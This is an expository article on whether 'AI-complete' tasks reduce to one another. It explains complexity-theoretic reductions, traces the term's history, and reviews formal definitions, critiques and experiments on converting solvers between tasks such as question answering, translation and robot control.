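# AI-complete tasks: do the hardest AI capabilities reduce to one another?

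## What does it mean to call a task AI-complete?

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a task AI-complete when they believe that solving it is as hard as building a machine with general, human-level intelligence, so that a solution to one such task would make it possible to solve the others. The usual examples are understanding ordinary language and seeing as well as a person does. The term dates from the 1980s and is modeled on "NP-complete", which describes a family of problems in theoretical computer science. Computer scientists have proved that an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem could be used to solve all the others efficiently.

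Forecasters use the idea of AI-completeness to estimate when AI will transform society. If the many tasks that machines cannot yet do are AI-complete, they may all present the same obstacle, and the transformation may be closer than the number of tasks suggests. Whether they share an obstacle depends on what it takes for a solution to one task to yield a solution to another. Computer scientists call this relationship a reduction and define it exactly.

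### How a reduction works

Given a map of towns with roads between some of them, the Hamiltonian path problem is to decide whether some route along the roads visits every town exactly once. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether some such route ends in a town with a road directly back to the start.

Suppose someone has a program for the cycle problem and wants to solve the path problem. They can add one new town to the map, draw a road from it to every old town, and run the cycle program on the enlarged map. If the old map has a path through all its towns, the new town connects the two ends of that path to make a loop. Conversely, any loop that visits every town on the enlarged map passes through the new town once, and removing that town leaves a path through all the old ones. So the cycle program's answer for the new map is always the correct answer to the path problem for the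 old map.

Two small maps show how this works. Four towns in a row, A–B–C–D, have a path but no cycle. Adding a town E with a road to each of them creates the cycle A–B–C–D–E–A, so the program correctly answers yes. The second map has a hub and three outlying towns, each with a single road to the hub. It has no path, because a traveller who goes from one outlying town through the hub to another is stuck there. Once the new town is added, each outlying town has exactly two roads, one to the hub and one to the new town. A cycle would need both roads of all three outlying towns and would have to pass through the hub twice, so the program correctly answers no.

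A reduction is a procedure that solves task A by calling a solver for task B. Computer scientists then say that A reduces to B. Here the path problem reduces to the cycle problem with little extra work. For a map of *n* towns, the reduction adds one town and *n* roads, then calls the solver once.

If A reduces to B, then B is at least as hard as A, apart from the work the procedure itself takes, because anyone who can do B can also do A. People often get this direction backwards, probably because in everyday English one reduces a big thing to a smaller one. The construction above doesn't help someone with a fast path program solve the cycle problem. For that they need a different construction. They can pick a town, add a duplicate of it with roads to the same neighbours, then attach one new dead-end town to the original and another to the duplicate. If the map started with three or more towns,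 any path must now run from one dead end to the other, and merging the duplicate back into the original turns the path into a loop. So the cycle problem also reduces to the path problem, but somebody had to find this second construction, and the first didn't guarantee that it existed.

The direction of a reduction matters in AI too. To argue that language understanding is AI-complete, one has to show that other tasks reduce to it, meaning that a perfect language system could be used to plan, prove theorems or interpret photographs. Showing that an engineer who had already solved planning and reasoning could build a language system from them is a reduction in the other direction. It puts an upper limit on the difficulty of language, but showing that language is AI-complete requires a lower limit.

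### Oracles and completeness

Theorists study such relations without waiting for real programs by imagining an oracle, a black box that solves every instance of one task, and working out what else could be solved by consulting it, possibly many times. For example, an oracle that only answers yes or no to the cycle question can be used to find the cycle itself, by deleting a road, asking again, and restoring the road if the answer has changed to no. Once every road has been tested this way, the remaining roads form the cycle. A map with a hundred roads takes about a hundred questions, whereas even twenty towns can be visited in more than two billion billion different orders.

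The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Hamiltonian cycle is in NP because the evidence is a list of towns in order, which is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

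In 1971, Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to a problem about logical formulas, by showing how to write out the run of any checking program as a formula. Reductions chain together, so after that, showing that another problem in NP was NP-complete took only one reduction from a problem already known to be NP-complete. Richard Karp used this in 1972 to build a list of 21 NP-complete problems, including Hamiltonian cycle.

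AI-completeness follows the same pattern. An AI-complete task is one that humans can do and to which every other task humans can do is said to reduce. An AI-hard task is at least as hard as an AI-complete one, whether or not humans can do it. Two features of the original concept are easy to overlook when it is applied to AI.

Completeness is a relation between problems and does not by itself make any of them difficult. For example, nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are hard. A fast method for one of them may exist, and it would lead to fast methods for all the others.

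The other feature is the limit on the procedure's running time. Without a limit, every task would reduce to every other, because the procedure could solve the whole task without using the oracle. For AI tasks, the limit should apply to the extra work, data, computation or time needed to turn a solver for one task into a solver for another. If a team with a perfect language system still needed fifteen years of research to turn it into a competent theorem prover, theorem proving would not reduce to language in any useful sense.

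### Where the word came from

Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, credited the term "AI-complete" to Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who had worked at MIT. He probably got it from her directly, since he thanked her for conversations in the same paper. In a footnote, he explained that the term is an analogy with NP-completeness and means that a problem is equal in difficulty to the central problem of AI, making computers as intelligent as people.

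Mallery was writing about software for analysing political texts, and he used the word to make a forecast. Because understanding natural language is AI-complete, he wrote, its full solution "may be quite distant". He and a colleague had already built a partial solution, which worked through more than a hundred pages of players' written accounts of a bargaining game once someone had put the English into a restricted, literal form. He expected systems to keep improving in the years before AI was solved, with people doing less of the rewriting each time. The borrowed logic, however, relies on an oracle, which solves every instance of its task. A program that handles restricted English is not an oracle for language, so arguments about what a complete solver could do don't automatically apply to it.

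In the same paper, Mallery cited a real hardness result, David Chapman's 1985 proof that a general and precisely defined form of planning is computationally intractable. (He reported the problem as both NP-complete and undecidable, which is impossible because every problem in NP is decidable.) He concluded that people and organisations, who do manage to plan, must use methods that need less computation, such as reusing old plans that worked. A task can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases that come up. For language, he had only the analogy, without an exact definition of the task or a proof.

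Erik Mueller had used the term a year earlier, in his 1987 doctoral thesis on programs that daydream. He called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and explained that solving any one problem in AI would mean solving all the others. The term entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, in 1991. The 1993 version of the entry states that the solution to such a problem "presupposes" a solution to the strong AI problem, which is building a human-level intelligence, and that the problem is "in other words, just too hard". It gives vision and natural language as examples, and notes that both look like self-contained modules but that every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require.

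The best-known list comes from an encyclopedia article that had a section on AI-complete tasks in 1992. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a revision of that article from the late 1990s, Stuart Shapiro defined an area as AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He added that researchers in such an area may see themselves as attacking the whole of AI from one side. He named six areas and gave a short reason for each.

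| Area | Reason | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | People have put nearly all knowledge into words, or could, and understanding words takes encyclopedic knowledge | A solver would contain the knowledge that other tasks need |
| Problem solving and search | Anything AI researchers study can count as a problem to solve | True because the label is so broad |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Together they are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence | Assertion |
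| Learning | The ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence | Conversion, at the cost of schooling |
| Vision | Interpreting images, in a broad enough sense, both needs and implies general intelligence | Depends on the meaning of "interpreting" |
| Robotics | Robots must cope with new circumstances, so they need to solve problems and learn | A solver would contain other abilities |

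Only the entry on learning comes close to describing a reduction. Shapiro describes building a learner and sending it to school, which is a procedure, and suggests that it would take teachers and time. The entry on language doesn't explain how a system would get from knowledge to ability. A system could hold an encyclopedia's worth of facts and still be unable to pick up a cup. The entry on robotics doesn't make clear which problem reduces to the other. If engineers must solve learning first and then install a learner in the robot, robotics depends on learning. To show that learning reduces to robotics, they would have to be able to extract the learner from the finished robot and use it for something else.

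Not every task in AI belongs on such a list, despite what Mueller's sentence implies. Shapiro recalled James Slagle's SAINT, the first program to solve symbolic integration problems at the level of first-year calculus students. It counted as AI when Slagle wrote it. Commercial software later did far more than SAINT could, and many people stopped regarding such software as AI, but the field's other problems were no closer to being solved.

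### Three different claims

Mueller, Mallery and the Jargon File used the term within about six years of one another, but not with quite the same meaning. Mueller meant that a solution to one AI-complete task would lead to solutions to the others. The Jargon File's examples mostly show that the tasks share requirements, since vision and language both turned out to need context and general understanding. Mallery's footnote compares how difficult the problems are. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

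Easy conversion is the claim that justifies the analogy with NP-completeness. It holds between two tasks when someone with a solver for the first could turn it into a solver for the second with much less effort than building one from scratch.

Sharing ingredients is a weaker relation between tasks than reduction. Two tasks may both need a large store of common-sense knowledge, or the ability to keep track of a long chain of steps, even if a solver for one wouldn't help anyone build a solver for the other. A popular argument for the special status of language supports only this weaker relation. The argument is that language reaches into nearly everything people think about, so a machine could not master it without mastering much of the rest. If this is right, a language system would have to contain many other abilities, but it remains an open question whether anyone could extract them and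 use them for other tasks.

The remaining claim is that the tasks are all very hard, and most arguments for AI-completeness establish no more than this. The usual argument is that nobody knows how to make a machine understand language or how to make one generally intelligent, that both problems have defeated able people for decades, and that they are therefore the same problem. This has some value as a rule of thumb, but it relies on people's sense of what is hard, which may be badly wrong. It also doesn't show that solving one problem would make the other easy, which is the essential step in complexity theory.

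One might teach mathematics to a system with perfect command of language as one teaches a child, by explaining things, setting exercises and correcting mistakes in plain words. But this may not be enough. Understanding each sentence of a proof is different from finding the next proof. The system also has to retain what it learns, which perfect comprehension of a single conversation does not guarantee. And someone has to write the lessons, which may be impossible for skills that people have but can't describe. One could try to estimate how much work each of these problems adds to turning command of language into another ability, which is more informative than just calling language "AI-complete".

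The difference between conversion and difficulty also separates two kinds of task that look alike before they are solved. Some tasks may be so hard that programmers will not solve them until general intelligence arrives by another route. Solving others would itself provide a means of building general intelligence. We should not expect a task of either kind to be solved long before everything else, but work on the task brings the rest closer only if it is of the second kind.

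### What a forecaster can take from each claim

Suppose a forecaster in the 1990s wanted to predict when Shapiro's six areas, all then unsolved, would be solved. If a solution to any one area could be converted into solutions to the others with little work, the task count (the number of separate tasks the forecast treats as still to be solved) would be one. The forecaster would estimate when the first area would be solved, then add time for converting that solution to the other five.

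If the areas only share some parts, the count lies between one and six, and the first success shows only that the shared parts can be built. Each remaining area still has parts of its own, such as the control of a robot's hands. The forecaster has to judge how large those parts are, and that judgement will usually matter more than the date of the first success.

If the six tasks are merely hard, they remain separate. Solving one might show that people had overestimated the difficulty of the others, which would be a reason to revise the forecast dates, but it would remove only that task from the list. A forecaster who counts the six as one because they are called "AI-complete" has assumed that a solution to one can be converted into solutions to the others with little extra work, often because of an argument that shows only that the tasks are hard. How much this mistake distorts the final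 probability depends on the length of the list and on how else the tasks are related.

Present-day forecasts usually start from a list of transformative capabilities instead. These are abilities that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution if machines had them, such as carrying out scientific research without human help or doing most of the work that people now do at a desk. This category is defined by effects on the world, not by difficulty for machines, so it need not coincide with the AI-complete tasks. Mueller's daydreaming program illustrates the difference. If daydreaming were AI-complete in the sense that a machine capable of it could be adapted to other hard tasks with little extra work, a machine that truly daydreamed would be among the most consequential inventions in history, because its owners could soon have it doing research. If daydreaming is merely very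 hard, the machine might not be useful for anything else.

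## Can AI-completeness be defined and proved?

Mallery, Shapiro and the Jargon File did not define "AI-complete" exactly enough to support a proof. Between 2003 and 2012, computer scientists published four attempts to do so. Cook and Karp had worked with problems that can be defined exactly, such as whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle. Nobody can define understanding English that exactly, so each of the four attempts includes people in its definition in some way.

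### Four attempts

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues set out a theory of the tests that websites use to keep out automated programs, such as reading a distorted word. They wanted a guarantee, like those in cryptography, that anyone who writes a program to pass the test must have solved a hard problem, so they had to define what a hard AI problem is.

They define an AI problem as a triple (*S*, *D*, *f*). *S* is a set of questions, *D* is a probability distribution for how often each question comes up, and *f* gives the right answer to each. For distorted words, *S* contains the images and *f* assigns each image its word. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with a probability above a threshold δ. A program solves the problem if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never exceeds a time limit τ. The problem is hard if no current program does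 this and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

A problem that is hard in this sense can stop being hard as soon as someone writes a new program. Von Ahn and colleagues reply that cryptography also relies on shared assumptions, such as the belief that nobody can factor 1024-bit numbers in a reasonable time. They also explain that nobody can prove that no program could pass the test if the brain is a mechanism, because the brain would then be a program that passes it.

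Their paper contains reductions. A test counts as a CAPTCHA only if some procedure turns any program that does well on it into a solution of a hard AI problem, which makes the test at least as hard as the problem. They also connect two families of image problems. In one, the program must recover the original from a distorted image. In the other, it only has to give the image's label, such as the word it contains. A program that recovers originals can also give labels, by finding the label of whatever it recovers. Conversely, recovering originals is the labelling problem with every image as its own label. These conversions take little computation, but the tasks they link were already similar. The definition also includes no notion of completeness, since a problem can be hard without any other problem reducing to it.

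In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) added a person to the standard model of a computer, the Turing machine, which works through a problem in simple steps. The machine can consult this person, which lets Shahaf and Amir classify a problem by how much of the work each does. To digitise an old book, for example, a person could type out every page, or a program could recognise most of the words and ask the person only about the smudged ones, which would take far less human effort.

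Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) describes several versions of the person in this model. In the simplest, the person answers any question of certain kinds in a single step. In others, the person takes longer over longer questions, answers correctly only with some probability, or does better when paid. The division of labour lets researchers record the gradual progress that Mallery expected, which the label "AI-complete" alone does not. Wang's *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (2026) studies a similar machine that replaces the person with an AI system whose answers vary at random in a way that depends on the context.

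In a two-page paper, *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010) sorted problems into classes based on their relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By Yampolskiy's account, they call a problem AGI-bound if solving it requires human-level intelligence, and AGI-hard if it is at least as hard as every AGI-bound problem. They consider the remaining problems to be of no interest to researchers in the field. But to classify a problem such as translation, one must already know whether it requires human-level intelligence, and people disagree about that.

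Yampolskiy's own definitions follow complexity theory most closely. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that takes a string of symbols as input and returns another string. One version, HumanBest, can do whatever any human mind can do. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds. An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve, and the rest of the scheme builds on that:

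| Class | Yampolskiy's condition |
|---|---|
| AI-complete | The human oracle can solve it, and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every AI problem into it |
| AI-hard | Some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time |
| AI-easy | A computer can solve it in polynomial time with an oracle for some AI problem |

AI-easy is a very wide class. It includes every AI problem, since each reduces to itself, and everything a computer can already do quickly without help.

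### The chain from the Turing test

With these definitions, Yampolskiy sets out to prove that particular tasks are AI-complete. He starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The human oracle can pass because it performs as humans do. He argues that every other AI problem converts into the test because each has an input string and an output string, so the judge can send the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. The conversion does little more than copy the question, so it runs in polynomial time.

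The next task is question answering. Someone with an oracle that answers questions as well as a person does could pass the Turing test by giving it each of the judge's remarks as a question and sending back its answer. Yampolskiy adds the condition that the questions must be able to carry information from earlier in the conversation. Without this condition, he thought, the problem was already within reach of machines such as IBM's Watson, which had just performed well against champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

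He then turns to speech understanding. Text-to-speech software can read any written question aloud, so an oracle for spoken questions can also handle written ones. Shahaf and Amir had used the same conversion to get from understanding language to understanding speech.

Yampolskiy classifies programming as AI-hard rather than AI-complete. He defines it as taking a description in ordinary language and writing a program that meets all its requirements, including unstated ones. A programming oracle could pass the Turing test if, for each of the judge's remarks, it were asked to write a program that replies as an average human would, so programming is at least as hard as the test. But people can't complete every programming assignment, so programming falls outside the AI problems. His example is "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which no human was known to be able to do.

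He excludes chess because a position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so an arrangement of the board can encode at most 237 bits. That is about thirty typed characters, too few for most questions a Turing-test judge would ask.

### What the proofs leave out

The first proof works because the Turing test allows any question. NP has a similar catch-all problem, which is to decide whether any piece of evidence would make a given checking program accept a given input within a given time limit. This problem is NP-complete almost by definition, so few people would have cared about that result alone. Cook's result was important because it showed that a problem about logical formulas, which doesn't mention checking programs, is also NP-complete. Karp then showed the same for problems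 about maps.

Yampolskiy never does this in his chain of reductions. Question answering is the Turing test without the judge, and it also allows any question. Speech understanding allows any question that someone can say aloud, but only if "understanding" includes answering, since perfect dictation software would only transcribe the judge's question. Programming, as he defines it, allows any request that someone can phrase as an assignment. The programming oracle could meet each assignment with a one-line program that prints a fixed reply, so all the difficulty is in knowing what to reply. To get a result as strong as Karp's, someone would have to start from a task that looks narrow and show how to encode arbitrary questions in it.

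The Turing test also doesn't match the better of the two human oracles, HumanBest. The test rewards imitation of a person, and a typical person who is asked to prove a difficult theorem will say that they can't, so a machine that gives the same reply passes. HumanBest can prove whatever the best mathematician can prove, so a solver for the ordinary Turing test need not solve every problem that HumanBest solves. The proof works for HumanAverage, or for a stricter test that accepts only expert answers. Yampolskiy's programming assignment requires the reply of an average human, so it fits the weaker version. But most people can't do original scientific research, so a forecaster might learn nothing about automating science from a task that is complete in the weaker sense.

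Tasks that don't consist of text cause a similar problem. Yampolskiy lets a computer convert formats for his human oracle, so that the oracle can watch a video that arrives as a string of bits. A person in an ordinary Turing test who received the same bits as typed text couldn't understand them, and a machine that imitated this person would fail too. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, mentions stronger versions of the test that add vision, touch, dancing and so on. A machine that passed these would have more abilities, but only because the examiners had added each one to the test.

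### Polynomial time and the giant table

Yampolskiy requires conversions to run in polynomial time, as complexity theorists do. That limit describes how the work grows as inputs get longer without end, so it makes sense for Hamiltonian cycle, where a map can have any number of towns. But Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to conversations of arbitrary length, since the test is about human beings, whose capacity for conversation is finite. Von Ahn and colleagues made a related point earlier, writing that their own AI problems "do not deal with asymptotics". A cryptographer who fears that someone can factor 1024-bit numbers can switch to 2048-bit ones, but the task of reading a distorted word cannot be made larger in this way.

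Aaronson supposes that two people never exchange more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A finite table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply that a particular person would give at each point. The number of entries would have about thirty billion billion digits, and the table would not fit in the observable universe. But because the table is finite, computability theory, which sets no limit on resources, doesn't rule out a machine that passes the test. Aaronson uses this to argue that anyone who thinks machines can't pass must say something about the resources a machine would need.

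The table also undermines Yampolskiy's definition. Looking up an answer to a finite problem takes at most a fixed number of steps, which counts as polynomial time. So if all human questions and answers have a maximum length, a converter could contain the table for whatever task it has to solve and solve it without using its oracle. The limit on running time is meant to prevent exactly this. Standard chess would then be AI-complete after all, as would naming the colour of a traffic light.

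The argument about chess has another problem. A reduction may consult its oracle many times, so the amount a single position can encode doesn't determine whether other problems reduce to chess. The size of the board matters more. Aaronson notes that theorists have proved chess on an *n* × *n* board complete for the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which is larger than the class solvable in polynomial time. A perfect player for boards of every size could therefore help solve a very wide range of problems unrelated to chess. Whether chess "encodes too little" thus depends on whether the board can grow, and for most human tasks nobody has defined what would correspond to a larger board.

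### The converter has to be weak

Complexity theorists also had to deal with converters that can do all the work when they looked for the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If we copy the definition of NP-completeness and allow polynomial-time converters, every problem in P is complete, because the converter can solve the problem itself. Theorists fixed this by restricting the converter, often to a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that, in general, a notion of completeness is informative only if the converter is weaker than the problems it connects, or at least if theorists have good reason to believe that it is.

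Aaronson applies the rule to an argument from the philosophy of mind. Some philosophers have claimed that a waterfall can be said to play chess, because one can read its motion as any computation by labelling its states suitably. Aaronson points out that using the waterfall would require a program to encode a chess position as a starting state of the water, and another to read a good move from the final state. He conjectures that any chess program which consults a waterfall could play equally well without it, because the encoding and decoding would do all the computation needed to choose the move.

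Yampolskiy's conversions pass this test because text-to-speech software can't answer the questions it reads out, so the oracle must supply all the answers. More ambitious claims of AI-completeness often fail it because the conversion would take years of research. The converter then includes the research team, and a group of skilled people can do most human tasks without an oracle. For the same reason, a reduction that used Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted machine as its converter would show very little unless it limited the person's share of the work.

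Even with a suitably weak converter, there might be no complete task. Aaronson considers the possibility that what humans are uniquely good at, such as painting or writing poetry, is incomparable with mathematical tasks like solving NP-complete problems, meaning that neither reduces efficiently to the other. Theorists know that incomparable problems exist. If human abilities include such pairs, even a perfect solver for one may not help with the other.

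### Reductions between robot tasks

Ho, Farid and Majumdar (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks*, include the limit on the converter in their definition. A robot's policy is a rule for choosing actions based on sensor readings. To use a policy for task 2 on task 1, they add an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each observation from task 1 into one the policy can handle, and the decoder turns the policy's action into an action for task 1. Task 1 reduces to task 2 if, for every successful policy for task 2, some encoder and decoder from a permitted class produce a successful policy for task 1. The researcher chooses the class, for example neural networks up to a certain size.

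In their simplest example, a robot must get past obstacles to a goal at the eastern edge of a map, but the only available policy is for reaching a goal at the northern edge. The encoder rotates the map a quarter turn so that the goal appears in the north. The decoder rotates the resulting moves back, so that "go north" becomes "go east". Neither step requires any knowledge of how to avoid obstacles. In another example, a robot arm must grasp an object seen through a camera that has been moved. The encoder has to work out how the scene would look from the camera's old position, which requires a model of the objects and perhaps a simulation of the scene. Ho and colleagues concede that this reduction may not be efficient, and by Aaronson's standard it is less informative, since the encoder does much of the visual processing.

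The definition needs to cover every successful policy because a particular robot may be good at task 2 and also have abilities that task 2 doesn't require. Converting that robot to task 1 would not show that task 1 reduces to task 2. The same applies to AI systems that have learned many things at once. If engineers adapt a translation system to write software, it may succeed because of something it learned that translation doesn't require.

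Ho and colleagues also measure how far a reduction falls short. They consider the policy for task 2 that is hardest to convert into one for task 1, with the best permitted encoder and decoder. The relative complexity of task 1 is the fraction of the required reward that the converted policy fails to earn, so it is 0 if the reduction works and 1 if the converted policy earns nothing. To estimate it, they trained a neural network to succeed at task 2 while being hard to convert, and trained an encoder and decoder to convert it.

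They tried this on a cart with a pole attached, which must keep the pole either balanced upright or hanging down for 200 time steps. The relative complexity of hanging with respect to balancing was close to 0, so a policy for balancing could be adapted to hanging. The relative complexity of balancing with respect to hanging settled at about 0.8, which means that the converted policies earned only about a fifth of the required reward. This agrees with the common-sense view that hanging is the easier task, but the result depended on the converter. When the decoder was a single linear layer, even hanging no longer reduced to balancing. Changing the size of the encoder made little difference.

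A forecaster can't run this procedure on tasks that machines haven't mastered, because it requires successful policies for both tasks. Computing the estimate also took longer than learning either task from scratch. The estimate covers the work a robot does while performing a task, but not the time and data needed to find the encoder and decoder, which make up much of the conversion effort that matters for a forecast. Ho and colleagues also expect that most pairs of quite different tasks, such as grasping an object and avoiding obstacles, don't reduce to each other at all.

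### Is learning to behave like a human NP-hard?

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. Their argument resembles one about AI-completeness because it uses a reduction and borrows from the theory of NP-completeness. But it is about how hard it is to obtain a solver, while AI-completeness is about how a solver for one human task would help solve the others. The 2024 claim could be true even if no human task reduced to any other.

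*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) sets out and disputes the argument by van Rooij and colleagues. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how humans behave in them. She must find a program, within a given length, that picks a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random choice would. To show that this is hard, they start from a problem already shown to be intractable and reduce it to the engineer's task. In that problem, one receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true. Anyone with a method for the engineer's task could solve this problem by running the method on the examples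 and checking whether the resulting program beats chance.

The reduction runs in the right direction, but Guerzhoy objects that it connects the wrong problems. The examples in the coin-toss problem can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to be unlearnable. The engineer's examples come from human beings, whose behaviour is highly structured. A method that learns from human examples might fail on the artificial ones and so not solve the coin-toss problem. The proof shows only that no efficient method learns from every source of examples, which computer scientists had known in broad terms since the 1980s.

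To show this, he replaces human behaviour in the proof with labelling photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do it in 2012. They succeeded partly because their design suited the structure of natural images, and the proof doesn't rule out a design that suits human behaviour equally well.

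The objection seems to defeat the proof. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and would need pen and paper for such algorithms. If the examples included the written steps, learning might become much easier, and if someone deliberately left the steps out, the failure to learn would not be very interesting. He doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable. A proof either way would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

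## Can a question-answering system translate, and can a translator answer questions?

One can also test AI-completeness without a general proof, by trying to convert a solver for one task into a solver for another. Translation and question answering make a good pair because researchers have worked on the conversion in both directions. Turning a question-answering system into a translator looks easy, since one can ask it for the translation, but getting answers from a system that only translates takes more ingenuity.

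### Rewriting tasks as questions

Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues pointed out in *Ask Me Anything* (2015) that most tasks involving text, and perhaps all of them, can be rewritten as questions about a passage. Translation becomes "What is the translation into French?", judging the sentiment of a film review becomes "What is the sentiment?", and working out what a pronoun refers to becomes "Who does 'their' refer to?".

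Kumar and colleagues built a neural network around this idea, the dynamic memory network, which goes over the passage several times and picks out different information each time. Asked where the football is, it might first find the sentence in which John puts the football down, then sentences about where John was. It averaged 93.6% correct on a set of twenty kinds of simple artificial puzzle, and also did well at classifying sentiment and labelling parts of speech. But they trained a separate copy for each problem, and their experiments didn't include translation.

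McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, went further and trained a single network on ten tasks together, all rewritten as questions. For comparison, they also trained a separate copy of the network on each task. The scores below run from 0 to 100, but the measure differs by task, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Task | Sample question | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
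|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Why does Southern California matter to the state and the country? (shortened) | 75.5 | 70.8 |
| Translation | What is the translation from English to German? | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Summarising | What is the summary? | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Inference between two sentences | Entailment, neutral, or contradiction? | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| Sentiment | Is this sentence positive or negative? | 88.1 | 86.2 |
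| Finding who did what to whom | What has something experienced? | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Extracting facts of a given kind | Who is the illustrator of *Cycle of the Werewolf*? | 15.6 | 28.0 |
| Tracking a restaurant booking | What is the change in dialogue state? | 84.4 | 80.6 |
| Writing database queries | What is the translation from English to SQL? | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| Working out a pronoun | Who had given help? Susan or Joan? | 52.4 | 48.8 |

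Joint training lowered the score on eight of the ten tasks and cut the translation score by more than a third. Most of the other losses were small, and the one for pronouns amounts to three sentences out of 82. Some of the loss may have occurred because the ten tasks shared a network with only as many adjustable parameters as each of the ten separate ones. McCann and colleagues got a better total score by training on question answering alone before adding the other tasks, but the translation score then fell further, to 13.7.

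The only large gain was in fact extraction, where the test covers kinds of fact that don't appear in training. This task was already very close to ordinary question answering, since both require finding a few words in an English text that answer a question about it. Translation has much less in common with the other nine tasks, and sharing a network with them made it worse.

### A common format is not a common ability

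Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, argued that question answering is only a way of posing a problem, much as multiple choice is. They proposed checking whether every question in a dataset can be replaced with a number. If the question is always "What is the sentiment?", the number 1 works just as well, and a network can learn the task without understanding the question. "When was Marie Curie born?" becomes a name and a number that stands for "When was this person born?" The replacement fails for questions that combine ideas in new ways, such as how many red blocks stand to the left of the largest ball, because there are too many of them to number and the wording matters.

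By this check, "What is the translation from English to German?" is just a label identifying the task for the network. *QA Dataset Explosion*, a 2021 survey of question-answering datasets, notes more generally that when a task is recast as a question, a system need not understand the question's wording.

A model's ability can vary widely between tasks that share a format. *CRoW* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2023) turned six tasks into yes-or-no judgements on whether a proposed output was acceptable. The bad outputs differed from good ones by a few words that made them violate common sense. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, scored 89.7 when it judged whether an action was safe and 89.6 on summaries of conversations. On English-to-French translations it scored 54.5, barely above the 50.8 for random guessing, while people scored 83.0. Asking it to reason step by step raised the French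 score to 64.7 but lowered its score on replies in conversation from 72.4 to 55.3. Other models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but its results still show that a shared format does not guarantee shared ability.

Translation still reduces to question answering if the system can answer every question, but only because "every question" includes requests for translations, as in Yampolskiy's question-answering proof. The reduction fails under a narrower definition. In the Decathlon's own question-answering task, every answer is a string of words copied from an English paragraph, so a perfect solver could not produce a German sentence unless the paragraph already contained it. A forecaster who hears that machines have "solved question answering" should therefore ask which questions they can answer before concluding that they can translate.

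### Reading an answer off a translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, gave the best-known argument that translation requires knowledge of the world. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing implement or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to pick one. People pick the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both kinds of pen are.

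Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, suggested that a machine could determine the meaning of a word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, but a program that relies on neighbouring words would translate "pen" as a writing pen both in "The pen was in the inkstand", where that is correct, and in "The inkstand was in the pen", where that is wrong. He also dismissed the idea of giving the machine all the facts it needed, which he called a "universal encyclopedia", because what people know has no end. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without having stored any of these further facts.

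Bar-Hillel argued that the two tasks require some of the same abilities, since good translation needs common sense. He added that choosing the meaning of "pen" is a step before translation proper. But his example can also serve as a small reduction of question answering to translation. Somebody who doesn't know whether a toy box would fit inside a writing pen could give the story to a perfect translator and see which word it uses for "pen".

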